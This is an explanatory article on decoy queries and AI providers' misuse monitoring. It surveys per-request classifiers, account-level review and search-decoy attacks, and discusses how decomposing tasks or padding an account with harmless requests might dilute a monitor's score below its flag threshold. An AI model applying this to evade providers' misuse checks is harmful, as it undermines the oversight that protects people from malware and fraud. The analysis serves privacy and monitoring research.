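# Whether decoy queries defeat AI providers' monitoring for misuse

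## What are decoy queries, and how do AI providers look for misuse?

A decoy query is a request that a person sends without needing the answer, so that an observer who sees all of that person's requests cannot tell which ones are real. Computer scientists also call decoys chaff or dummy queries, and they use the term query obfuscation for mixing them with real queries to protect privacy. Much of the early work concerned web search. A search company can log what each user looks up and infer the user's interests or traits from the log, which is known as profile inference. A user who objects but cannot stop the logging can still fill the log with decoys.

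AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise the same worry, because the company that runs the assistant receives every request. The company also checks these requests for misuse, meaning use of its AI that breaks its rules or the law, such as writing malware or running a fraud. Someone misusing an assistant might want to hide a few requests among many decoys. To the provider, this person could look much like someone who only wants privacy, because both accounts would be full of miscellaneous requests, some of which nobody wanted answered. A tool that protects privacy might therefore also hide misuse, and a monitor that can distinguish a fraudster's real requests from decoys may be able to do the same for someone with an embarrassing illness. Whether decoys would hide misuse depends on how providers look for it, and the makers of the early search tools had a different observer in mind.

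### TrackMeNot

TrackMeNot is a free extension for the Firefox browser that Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in August 2006. It ran in the background and periodically sent invented searches to AOL, Yahoo!, Google and MSN, the large search engines of the day. People had downloaded it more than 350,000 times by the time Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) described its design in a book chapter.

Michael Zimmer published part of the extension's log from 21 August 2006. In 104 seconds it sent 18 searches, seven of them to Google and five to AOL. They included "copper wabbits", "sidecar fudge" and "grinds replicator". The extension drew these pairs from a word list that allowed over three million combinations. A commenter on the website BoingBoing pointed out that the list was limited, every decoy had two words, and nobody ever clicked on a result, all of which might help Google's engineers filter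 out the decoys. The next version sent queries of one to six words, used terms from actual searches and varied the timing more. Later versions picked new terms from the results of their own earlier searches, so each user's copy came to use different terms. Howe recalled in *Surveillance Countermeasures* that critics still doubted this would hold up against machine learning, and several research groups later tested it.

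TrackMeNot's makers wanted to stop search companies from building profiles of users. On their website, they trace public concern to August 2005, when the US Department of Justice subpoenaed Google for a week's worth of search records, without identifying information. Google refused, and in March 2006 a federal court ordered it to hand over 50,000 web addresses but no search queries. Court documents showed, however, that AOL, Yahoo! and Microsoft had already complied with similar requests. AOL also released data on individual searchers, which put the matter on the front page of the *New York Times*. Howe and Nissenbaum thought that new laws would take too long and that search companies had no interest in limiting themselves, so they wanted a tool that users could run on their own. They wrote that it might not radically change the state of privacy, and they meant it partly as a protest. Google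 later removed it from the Chrome store and told its users that it contained malware. It is still available for Firefox, where the listing for *TrackMeNot* by Howe, Nissenbaum and Janoss shows about 13,000 users.

The observer here is a company that answers every search and tries to combine the searches into a profile of each customer. It forbids no searches, and any single search hardly affects the profile. An AI provider's misuse checks, by contrast, start with the individual request.

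### One request, and the checks around it

A question about computer security can reach OpenAI's models through ChatGPT or through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests. OpenAI has published more about its checks on computer security, biology and chemistry than about most of its other checks, because it fears the worst harm in these areas.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, which is the first obstacle to misuse. It also uses per-request classifiers, which are models that score one request or answer for harm without the account's history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes how these classifiers work together. A fast classifier checks only whether a message is related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Messages on other topics get no further check from this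 system. If the message is related, a slower reasoning model works out where the answer falls in a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. If this classifier detects signs that something harmful is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from the year before, described the same combination of topic classifier and reasoning model for biology, where it covered the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

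The user notices only a delay or a missing answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about these checks does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. In an earlier version of that help page, OpenAI said users might see a notice depending on the request "and recent activity on your account", and it also quoted an older notice about conversations with "multiple flags". A person's recent requests can therefore affect how the system treats a new one.

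Anthropic similarly monitors its Claude models with classifiers, which are themselves versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Google's automated systems scan use of its Gemini models for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

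### From the request to the account

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful. The threat model also covers repeated attempts and the takeover of a trusted customer's account, but it does not explicitly mention padding an account with harmless requests.

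To catch this kind of misuse, a provider needs account-level detection, which judges an account by its requests over time. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes the simplest published version. OpenAI sorts requests into risk thresholds. An organisation that "repeatedly" reaches the high ones gets an error message instead of an answer, and a warning by email. If it continues beyond a set time, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

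The Astra document describes what happens between the warning and the ban. Accounts that reach certain risk levels may go to a deeper automated review, and some then go to a manual one. OpenAI looks there for signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. It can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or cut off the riskiest capabilities. The per-request checks are also stricter for accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, with the model refusing a wider range of security questions and the monitors taking in more context.

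It is not always clear whose record it is. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's API may have thousands of users behind a single account, and one of them could get all the others cut off. OpenAI's answer is the safety identifier, a code that the app's developer attaches to each request and that stays the same for each end user. As OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains, the developer should hash the username or email address (scramble it into a code) so that OpenAI does not learn who the person is. With an identifier in place, OpenAI can act against one person:

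- It may delay that user's answers while it runs additional checks, and show nothing if the check fails.
- When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from the model completely. It says that it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

Developers do not have to use identifiers, but under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation does not use them, suspicious activity beyond a set threshold can lead to the whole organisation losing access, at least temporarily. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Much of the provider's linkage, its ability to tell that requests or accounts belong to the same person or group, thus depends on work that developers do. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic likewise lets customers choose whether to send user IDs, and asks them to hash any they send.

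Anthropic goes further, at least in what it has published, by examining an account's activity as a whole through a method it calls hierarchical summarization. A model condenses each exchange into a short structured summary, and Anthropic says a further step then summarises those summaries to show broader patterns of use. The company developed this method for Claude's ability to operate a computer and also uses it to look for potential cyber misuse. The aim is to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation in which each post is unremarkable. *Clio* (2024) presents a separate Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations and has found coordinated misuse that was not visible in any single conversation.

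Google says less about its methods. If a project on its Gemini API "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", staff may review it by hand. Google keeps the API's prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. The rules for its business customers depend on the model and the contract. For ordinary models, Google Cloud may log prompts after a classifier detects something suspicious, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For Google's own frontier models, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, even if nothing has been flagged, and analyse usage patterns. It logs everything sent to certain outside models it hosts, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, unless the customer has an exemption.

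These differences matter because account-level detection needs records of past interactions. Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. (OpenAI can apparently still keep a count of flags, since its cybersecurity rules let it limit these customers too once they pass a threshold.) The company was testing a replacement, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions without OpenAI's staff being able to read them. The company would receive only the type of problem and its severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention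 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic instead required business users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. Both approaches take some privacy away from ordinary customers.

### People, and penalties

Software does most of the monitoring, but people make many of the harder decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, explains that trained reviewers assess flagged accounts and conversations. They consider the exchange that caused the flag, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the person's intent. They may dismiss the case, refer it for closer investigation or find a violation. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new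 ones, though users can appeal. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others.

Some penalties come before a person has judged the case. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the activity, and it admits that it is still tuning the system and will occasionally catch legitimate researchers. Google's steps for the Gemini API are an email to the developer, usage limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closing the account.

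### How to tell a good monitor from a bad one

Research on monitors relies on four measures, which a small example can illustrate. In this example, a monitor gives each of ten accounts a suspicion score. Two of the accounts are misusing the service, and they score 0.9 and 0.4. The other eight are harmless. One belongs to a computer security student and scores 0.6, and the other seven score below 0.3. The provider flags every account above 0.5, so it flags the misuser who scored 0.9 and the student.

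| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful cases that the monitor catches | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are harmful | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | 1 of 8, or 12.5% |
| AUC | chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one | 15 of 16 pairs, or about 0.94 |

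The first three measures depend on the threshold the provider chooses. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 would catch both misusers without flagging any more harmless accounts, which would raise recall to 100% and precision to two in three. AUC is the same whatever the threshold. Two harmful accounts and eight harmless ones make sixteen possible pairs, and the harmful account scores higher in all but one, where the misuser at 0.4 scores below the student at 0.6. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

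Even with an AUC of 0.94, the monitor's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common misuse is among all cases. If 100 of a million accounts belonged to misusers, a monitor with the same 50% recall and 12.5% false-positive rate would catch 50 of them and flag about 125,000 harmless people, so roughly one flag in 2,500 would be right. No review team could work through that list, so the provider would have to raise its threshold and miss more misusers. If harmless requests lower a harmful account's score, decoys could help it avoid being flagged by bringing the score just below that threshold, which the provider cannot set very low.

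### What the providers do not disclose

OpenAI does not publish its thresholds, or how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly". It keeps a fuller report on Astra's safeguards internal and omits anything that might help attackers from the public summary. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* also mentions "rules and thresholds" that trigger automated action, but does not give them. The secrecy is easy to defend, since people could use published limits to work out how far they can go, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the limits work.

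The companies release some test results, mostly for single requests. The monitor for biological and chemical risks that OpenAI introduced with its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. This recall figure is flattering because the test did not account for users who reword a blocked request and try again. For Astra, OpenAI reports results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (its recall) and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 4.7%. These numbers include refusals by the model itself, so they do not measure the monitor alone. OpenAI also tests its two-step monitor offline, on a set of deliberately hard cases drawn from real traffic,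 its own investigations and synthetic examples. Scores on this set are useful for comparing versions of the monitor, but they are a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use, and they do not measure how well OpenAI judges whole accounts.

Anthropic's count of appeals is the closest thing to a public record of account-level mistakes. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or roughly one for every 24 appeals. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or roughly one for every 31. These figures don't give an error rate, because most people whom Anthropic banned in 2024 never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent. They also don't measure recall, because users whom Anthropic failed to ban had nothing to appeal.

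The most important missing detail about decoys is probably how a provider combines many requests into one judgement of an account. A monitor that counts high-risk requests will reach the same total however many harmless ones surround them, but one that averages risk across all requests will rate the account as less risky with every recipe or homework question added. OpenAI's use of the word "repeatedly" suggests a count, at least for the warning email. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how their deeper reviews weigh the rest of an account's history, so most of what outsiders know about dilution comes from monitors that researchers built and tested themselves.

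## How were fake search queries told apart from real ones?

Researchers first tested decoys on search engines, and the results in this section come from that work. Most are based on a single log of 21 million searches by about 650,000 people, which AOL released in 2006. The observer is the search company, which has to separate each customer's real queries from the decoys. Recall, precision and the false-positive rate are defined as they are for misuse, except that real queries replace harmful cases and decoys replace harmless ones.

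### A few months of someone's searches

An early paper tried to filter out TrackMeNot's decoys for just one user. Peddinti and Saxena ran the first larger test in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010). They could not recruit volunteers, because few people who worry about search privacy will let researchers record their searches, so they used the searches of 60 people in the AOL log. They set up a separate copy of Firefox with TrackMeNot for each person. Over a month, a program replayed that person's May 2006 searches to Google while the extension sent decoys. Because Peddinti and Saxena knew which queries were real, they could check the observer's guesses.

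The imaginary search company started with each person's searches from March and April, before the TrackMeNot extension was in use, and a log of 42,334 decoys that another copy of the extension had sent in a week. A real search company would already have the search history, and it could get the decoys by installing the extension itself.

The classifiers were free, standard programs with their default settings. They treated each query as a set of words and learned which words were typical of the person's queries and which were typical of TrackMeNot's. The dates of the queries were little help in a trial with two people, and Peddinti and Saxena left them out afterwards. In that trial, logistic regression (a common statistical method for sorting things into classes) found 92.6% of one person's real queries from the words alone and 14.4% from the dates alone. For the other person, it found 85.2%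 from the words alone and 10.6% from the words and dates together.

On average, the company identified 48.88% of the real queries and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. The share of real queries it identified ranged from below 10% for some people to 100% for others. That share averaged only 11.5% for people with at most ten searches in the log, probably because the classifiers had so little data to learn from.

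The average somewhat overstates how well a real company could do, because it uses the best result from three classifiers, and the company would have to choose one without knowing the answers. Ten of the 60 people also raise the average a lot. The classifiers found more than 99.9% of their real queries, compared with an average of about 39% for everyone else. These ten people belonged to two groups of five, one of which searched only at weekends. Peddinti and Saxena explain that any query this group sent to Google on a weekday must be a decoy, but this can't be the reason for the result if the classifiers ignored the dates. The other group searched on weekdays too.

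Even if a classifier mistakes very few decoys for real queries, a company monitoring for misuse can end up with mostly decoys when enough of them are sent. Peddinti and Saxena replayed one person's searches with TrackMeNot set to different speeds. Logistic regression found 56.25% of the real queries at every speed, and they concluded that sending more decoys might not hide a person any better. At the fastest setting, ten decoys a minute, it mistook 0.06% of the decoys for real queries. If TrackMeNot ran at that speed day and night for a month, it would send 432,000 decoys, and about 260 would be mistaken for real queries. Most people in the AOL log made fewer than 100 searches in three months. The company would find over half of such a person's searches, but most of the queries it classified as real would be decoys.

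Two further tests suggest that the company needed labelled examples from the user's own search history. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different person's history, the classifiers found none of the real queries of the three people tested. They had evidently not learned to recognise human searches in general. Clustering programs, which sort items into groups without labelled examples, put real queries and decoys together, though Peddinti and Saxena did not try to tune these programs.

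Peddinti and Saxena (2014), in *Web search query privacy*, later extended the work to Tor, a network that passes queries through relays so that the search engine cannot see where they came from. With Tor, the search engine has to work out who sent a query rather than whether the query is real. Peddinti and Saxena found that a short search history and standard machine learning were enough to break the protection of both tools.

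### Grouping queries by meaning

Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, tried to identify real queries without using a customer's search history, which a search company might not have for a new customer. They relied on people often searching for several related things in a row, such as flights, then hotels, then the weather when planning a holiday. TrackMeNot picked each query at random from a list of 100 to 200, so neighbouring decoys were usually unrelated.

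Three people used the extension on their own computers. It sent about ten decoys an hour, the default, and extra bursts after real searches. A program scored how closely the words in each pair of queries were related. For most of the data, it based the score on how the words occur in Wikipedia. A clustering program then grouped related queries. Al-Rfou and his co-authors labelled the largest cluster real and ignored the rest, because they only wanted to show that an observer could identify some real queries with confidence.

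| Queries in the data set | Real queries in the largest cluster | Decoys in the largest cluster | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 131 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | 13 | 2 | 86.7% | 18.8% |
| 600 | 4 | 9 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

(The counts for the last data set would give a precision of 31%, not 12.5%. Most of the cluster is decoys either way.)

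The method worked on the two smallest sets, each from a single day, and failed on the largest. Al-Rfou and colleagues explain that TrackMeNot took several queries from the same news source, so over a longer period related decoys accumulated into large clusters of their own. This is plausible, but real queries also made up a smaller share of the largest set. Judging by the recall figures, about 34 of the 79 queries in the smallest set (43%) were real, compared with around 60 of the 600 in the largest (10%). With three people and four data sets, there is no way to tell how much each factor mattered.

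Also in 2012, Balsa and colleagues built a general model of tools that send dummy queries. In *OB-PWS*, they used it to analyse the designs of six such tools and found vulnerabilities, so TrackMeNot was not unusually weak.

### SimAttack

*SimAttack* (2016) describes an attack of the same name and tests it on people who searched much more than Peddinti and Saxena's 60. The researchers thought that testing those 60 people showed little about heavy users, who are most at risk because a search company knows the most about them. They chose 100 people from the 1,000 most active in the AOL log, all with at least 500 searches in three months. Two thirds of each person's searches went into a profile for the observer, and the remaining third were the real queries that the attack had to find. The researchers then wrote their own version of TrackMeNot and added 14,880 decoys per person, the number it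 would send in a month at 60 an hour, eight hours a day.

The attack scores how closely a new query matches the profile:

1. It removes small words, numbers and dates from the query, and cuts the other words down to their stems, so that "flights" and "flight" count as the same word.
2. It compares the query with every past query in the profile, using a measure called Dice's coefficient. This is twice the number of words the two queries share, divided by the total number of words in both. "Knee surgery recovery" and "knee surgery cost" share two words out of six in total, so they score 2 × 2 / 6, or about 0.67. Queries with no words in common score 0.
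3. It combines these scores into one number between 0 and 1. The best match provides half of the weight, the next best a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on.

So a query that resembles several earlier ones gets a high score. In the simpler version of the attack, the observer labels every query that scores above 0.5 as real. This method found 36.8% of real queries with a precision of 62.4%.

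The better-known figure of 45.3% comes from an observer that also knows which news feeds TrackMeNot uses to make its decoys. The extension came with a default list of four feeds, so a search company could reasonably know them for many users. The observer makes 14,880 decoys from the same feeds and builds a decoy profile from them. It labels a query real if it is closer to the person's profile than to the decoy profile. Precision rose to 87.1%, so about one in eight of the queries it labelled real was a decoy.

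The researchers also tried the logistic regression method from the earlier work on these 100 people. Its precision was 29.8%, so about seven in ten of the queries it labelled real were decoys, although the paper's combined score implies that it still found about half of the real ones. Even a very low false-positive rate can reduce precision this much when there are thousands of decoys. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, had a much higher precision of 77.8%.

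Changing the number of decoys had the same effect as in 2010. Recall stayed the same from one decoy an hour to 60, because SimAttack compares each query with the profile separately and the number of decoys doesn't affect a real query's score. Precision was almost 100% at one decoy an hour but fell as the number rose, because each extra decoy was another query that SimAttack could mistake for a real one.

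### GooPIR

GooPIR is a program that hides a search inside a longer one. It joins the real query to several invented ones with the word OR, sends them all to Google, and filters the results for the user. Each invented query has as many words as the real one, and its words are about as common. GooPIR's makers assumed that the observer knew nothing about the user. With the default of three fakes, such an observer would have one chance in four of guessing the real query.

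SimAttack scores each part of the combined search against the user's profile and picks the highest-scoring part. If no part shares a word with the profile, it gives no answer. The paper reports results for different numbers of fake queries, and the rates of wrong answers and of no answer can be calculated from a breakdown of the failures.

| Outcome | One fake | Seven fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the real query | 60.2% | 50.6% |
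| Picks a fake | 8.4% | 29.2% |
| Gives no answer | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| For comparison, success of a blind guess | 50% | 12.5% |

With one fake, SimAttack found 60.2% of the real queries, while a coin toss would find 50%. Unlike a coin toss, it gave an answer for only 69% of the searches, and it was right in 88% of those cases. With seven fakes, it still found half of the real queries, four times as many as a blind guess would, but only 63% of its answers were right. Accuracy fell because more fakes mean more chances that one of them contains a word from the person's past searches.

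### What SimAttack's figures leave out

The 45.3% and 50.6% figures are for very active people with long histories. When the researchers gave the observer only 5% of each profile, recall fell to 15.3% against TrackMeNot, even when the observer knew the news feeds, and to 19.3% against GooPIR with seven fakes, which is not far above a blind guess. An ordinary user in 2006 probably had a profile between these extremes, though search companies can keep records for much longer than the three months in the AOL log.

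The researchers also made the decoys from headlines they collected from August to October 2014, while the real searches were from 2006. They found that 85.6% of the words in the decoys appeared somewhere in the AOL log, but people in 2006 may not have used those words as often or in the same combinations. Names and events that were in the news in 2014 could have made some decoys easier to spot than they would have been in real use. Peddinti and Saxena's 2010 test has a similar problem, because it mixed searches from 2006 with decoys from several years later. They argued that most searches don't depend on the date, but their decoys came partly from news feeds, which do.

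Recall also does not measure how much a company learns. People tend to search for an illness more than once, so the company may need only a few of the 45.3% to work out that someone has diabetes. But if a person has only one sensitive search to hide, an average over thousands of queries is a poor guide to whether the company would find it.

Finally, the observer knew whose queries it was reading. The researchers repeated the TrackMeNot test with all 100 people's queries and decoys arriving anonymously, so the observer also had to guess the sender. Recall fell from 45.3% to 35.4%, and precision from 87.1% to 14.7%. An observer whose customers log in usually knows who sent each query.

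### Newer tests, and a scheme from 2025

Researchers have continued to propose search decoys but have not always tested them against an observer who tries to remove them. Wei, Gu and colleagues (2021) built OB-WSPES, a system for comparing how well decoy schemes withstand modern attacks.

In SimAttack's tests, extra decoys made the observer's list less accurate without removing any real queries from it. Whether that counts as more privacy depends on what the observer does with the list. A company choosing advertisements can tolerate many more mistakes than one that has a person read each query.

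In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025) instead measured what a working search engine infers about a user who sends decoys. Their tool sends random dictionary words in several languages. They tested it on Seznam.cz, a Czech search engine that shows users the interests it has inferred from their searches. The users were scripts with new accounts. Over ten days, each account sent 300 Czech queries about sport, technology and travel, such as searches for plane tickets or the Winter Olympics. One account also sent 90 random queries a day.

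The interests that Seznam.cz listed for this account became clearly different from those of an account without decoys, but the search results changed only slightly. In further runs, more random queries changed the list of interests further, and decoys that started on the sixth day still altered an established profile. More decoys therefore helped here, though they had not in the earlier attacks on TrackMeNot.

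This is probably because nobody was trying to filter out the decoys. Firc and colleagues assume that the search engine builds its profile from everything it receives, and they did not test whether a classifier could separate their random words from the real queries. They acknowledge that a more determined company could do so afterwards, for example by looking for unrelated topics or for searches that never lead to a click. The sample was also small, with essentially one account per condition. The statistical tests compared daily readings from one account with those from another, so they do not show how much the effect would vary between people. None of the accounts reflected a real person's habits. The experiment shows that decoys can mislead an ordinary profiling system, at least on Seznam.cz, but it does not show that they would still work if the company tried to filter them out.

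### Why a person's past helps

Most of these attacks rely on the fact that a person's real queries resemble their past searches, while generated ones often do not. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, modeled this mathematically. In their model, a tool sends each real query together with a fixed number of decoys, and the observer sees the whole block. The observer also knows how the tool works and how likely this person is to send any given query. They assumed this much knowledge because they wanted guarantees that would hold against the best-informed observer.

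The observer's best guess then follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For each query in the block, the observer multiplies two numbers:

P(this query is real, given the block) ∝ P(the person sends this query) × P(the tool produces this block, if this query is real)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a block contains one query about knee surgery and one about tractor parts, and this person is 200 times as likely to send the knee query. If the tool was equally likely to produce this block whichever query was real, the odds are 200 to 1 that the knee query is real. The observer will reject the decoy even if thousands of other people make that search every day, because this person is unlikely to.

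SimAttack and the classifiers of 2010 are rough versions of this calculation. They use shared words to estimate what a person is likely to search for, and the second version of SimAttack also estimates what the tool is likely to produce. This explains why the classifiers found nothing when Peddinti and Saxena gave them somebody else's history, and why SimAttack got worse as its profiles got smaller. The clustering study is a partial exception, since it had no history and instead compared the queries with each other, relying on a person's searches from the same day being related.

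Houssiau and colleagues also proved a limit on what decoys can do in this model. They wanted a tool to hide the topic of the real query, and also to hide the exact query from an observer who later learns the topic from another source, but they show that these aims conflict. If someone searches for hiking in Sardinia and all the decoys are about hiking in Sardinia too, the observer learns the topic immediately. If the decoys are about other things, an observer who hears that this person is going to Sardinia can pick out the real query. The tool they built for a simplified setting gave much less protection than even the theoretical limit allows.

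Houssiau and his co-authors also criticize how people have promoted these tools. TrackMeNot's makers meant it partly as a protest, but its website tells users that it makes accurate profiles significantly harder to build. Houssiau and his co-authors think this claim gives users a false sense of security, particularly because a company that has kept old queries can later apply an attack that did not exist when the user sent them.

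An observer who relies on a person's past searches can also miss real queries, because people sometimes search for something new. In SimAttack's test on anonymous queries, about three quarters of the real queries that the attack missed shared no keyword with the person's earlier ones. The TrackMeNot version uses the same score, which is zero for such a query. Without other information, it would label somebody's first search about a newly diagnosed illness as a decoy.

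## Do decoy prompts hide a person's interests when the service is an AI assistant?

The attacks on search decoys mostly compared words. The company behind an AI assistant could use a language model to compare meanings instead, and connect a user's first question about insulin with last month's questions about thirst and tiredness. But people who want to hide their interests can also use a language model to write decoys that somebody might really ask, unlike phrases such as "sidecar fudge", which TrackMeNot sent.

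Prompts also reveal more than searches do. *PROMPTPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tell assistants about their jobs, health, relationships and money, often in detail. In its example, a person gives an age and a town, mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a therapist nearby. Even if the age, town and diagnosis were deleted, the request for a therapist would remain. A language model could attach an average of 1.93 advertising labels to each prompt even when the prompts contained no names or other identifying details. Many assistants also remember earlier conversations, so the provider may already have a profile to compare with a new prompt.

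Decoys also cost more with an AI assistant than with a search engine. Searches are free, but AI providers often charge by the amount of text, and each decoy produces a full answer that somebody has to pay for.

### The price of enough decoys

The number of decoys a prompt needs grows quickly with each sensitive detail it contains. Suppose a question mentions an employer and an illness, and the person wants ten possibilities for each. An observer who already knows the employer can discard every version that names a different one, so each employer has to appear with each illness. That takes 10 × 10 = 100 prompts, including the real one, and a third detail with ten possibilities would raise the number to 1,000.

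*ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, reduces this number by splitting the question into simpler ones. If each simpler question contains only one of the two details, ten versions of each are enough, which makes 20 prompts instead of 100. With k versions of each of m details, the total falls from k^m to k × m. Software on the user's computer splits the question, writes the decoys, sends everything and combines the answers to the real questions, so the provider does not need to cooperate. The scheme assumes that the provider answers every prompt normally but would like to know which ones are real.

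The main attraction of decoys is that they do not make the answers worse, because the provider still receives the real questions intact. Splitting a question and recombining the answers does reduce accuracy somewhat. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 79.1% of the time when asked directly and 73.3% through ConfusionPrompt. Two older methods that protect a question by changing its wording scored 53.3% and 53.7%, little better than guessing. A smaller model that ran entirely on the user's computer, and so sent the provider nothing, scored 64.6%. These figures are from 2024, and the gap between local and online models may have changed since then.

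Mai and colleagues' scheme took about 30 seconds per question to generate decoys with five versions of each detail, the weakest protection they timed, and 161 seconds with 30 versions. They said that more privacy required more queries but did not make the answers worse. They thought the scheme would suit banks and healthcare organisations, which have strong reasons for privacy and can afford the extra queries.

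Two years later, *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author, tried to lower the cost by letting users share decoys. The method relies on many people asking nearly the same thing. Thousands might want career advice, for example, with only the profession differing. An intermediary groups these questions, adds versions with other professions, shuffles them all and passes them to the provider. Users encrypt their private details so that the intermediary cannot read them. The provider can read every prompt but does not learn who sent it. This protection fails if the intermediary and the provider share what they know, although an extended version uses several intermediaries and needs only one of them to be honest.

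Answers through SharedRequest were almost as good as answers to questions asked directly. On medical questions, GPT-4o's answers scored 8.74 out of 10 through SharedRequest and 8.81 when asked directly. If users first shortened their questions, which makes them easier to group, the score fell to 8.40. Across all the tests, the average loss from shortening was about 4.9%.

Mai and colleagues report that sharing cut costs by a factor of up to 5.6 compared with each person sending their own decoys. The scheme is probably still expensive compared with ordinary use. The business questions in their tests had about 49 fake versions each, so even after a 5.6-fold saving a person would pay for roughly nine answers to get one. The largest saving required batches of 5,000 questions in which a few kinds were very common. With batches of 100, costs fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.1. These figures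 assume that the provider charges once for identical prompts, which current services may not do. The team suggests adding another intermediary to remove the duplicates.

### Adding a decoy or changing the prompt

Instead of adding decoys, people can remove or disguise what they want to hide. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of treating a sensitive detail before it leaves the user's computer:

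- Redaction deletes the detail, such as the person's age.
- Abstraction makes it vaguer, so that "depression" becomes a health problem.
- Replacement swaps it for something similar, such as a neighbouring town.
- A decoy leaves the detail alone and adds an alternative. The prompt asks about a dentist as well as a therapist, and the software removes the dentist from the answer.

They tested these on 2,182 real opening messages to chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stood in for the provider. It answered each message and listed the interests and traits it could infer, using a set of labels from the advertising industry. The privacy score measures how much this list changed after treatment, and the usefulness score measures how much of the original answer remained. Both run from 0 to 1.

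| Treatment of every detail found | Privacy | Usefulness | Prompts with both scores high (split at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redaction | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replacement | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Abstraction | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |

(Untreated prompts do not score exactly 0 and 1 because GPT-4.1 varied a little each time, and because about 11% of the prompts revealed nothing that it could label.)

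Decoys scored best on both measures, largely because people tend to mention details that matter to the answer. About two thirds of the sensitive details scored above 0.6 for importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Redacting the most important third reduced usefulness roughly four to five times as much as redacting the least important third. Abstraction was slightly better than decoys when the user wanted only light protection.

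The full PromptPET system chooses one of the four treatments for each detail, using rules that a language model improved by trial and error. It chose a decoy 84.8% of the time. At full strength, 73.8% of prompts scored well on both measures, compared with 73.7% for decoys alone, so the other three treatments added almost nothing at that setting. PromptPET added a median of 11.6 seconds per prompt, while the provider's response took 4.7 seconds.

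I would not take the privacy score for decoys at face value,

 because the calculation favours them. In the therapist example, the provider's list would contain both a therapist and a dentist. An exact match with the real interest counts as 1, a very different label in the same category can count as low as −1, and the score uses the average. A list can therefore include the person's real interest and still earn a perfect privacy score. Redaction gets no such help, since it adds no misleading labels to bring the average down. The 0.77 for decoys describes a profile with false entries mixed in, which might spoil an advertiser's targeting. It does not mean that the real interest has disappeared.

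### Can the provider pick out the real prompt?

ConfusionPrompt and SharedRequest both tested their schemes against observers who knew how the schemes worked, simulated by classifiers trained on examples of real and fake prompts. PromptPET did not test its scheme against observers with that knowledge.

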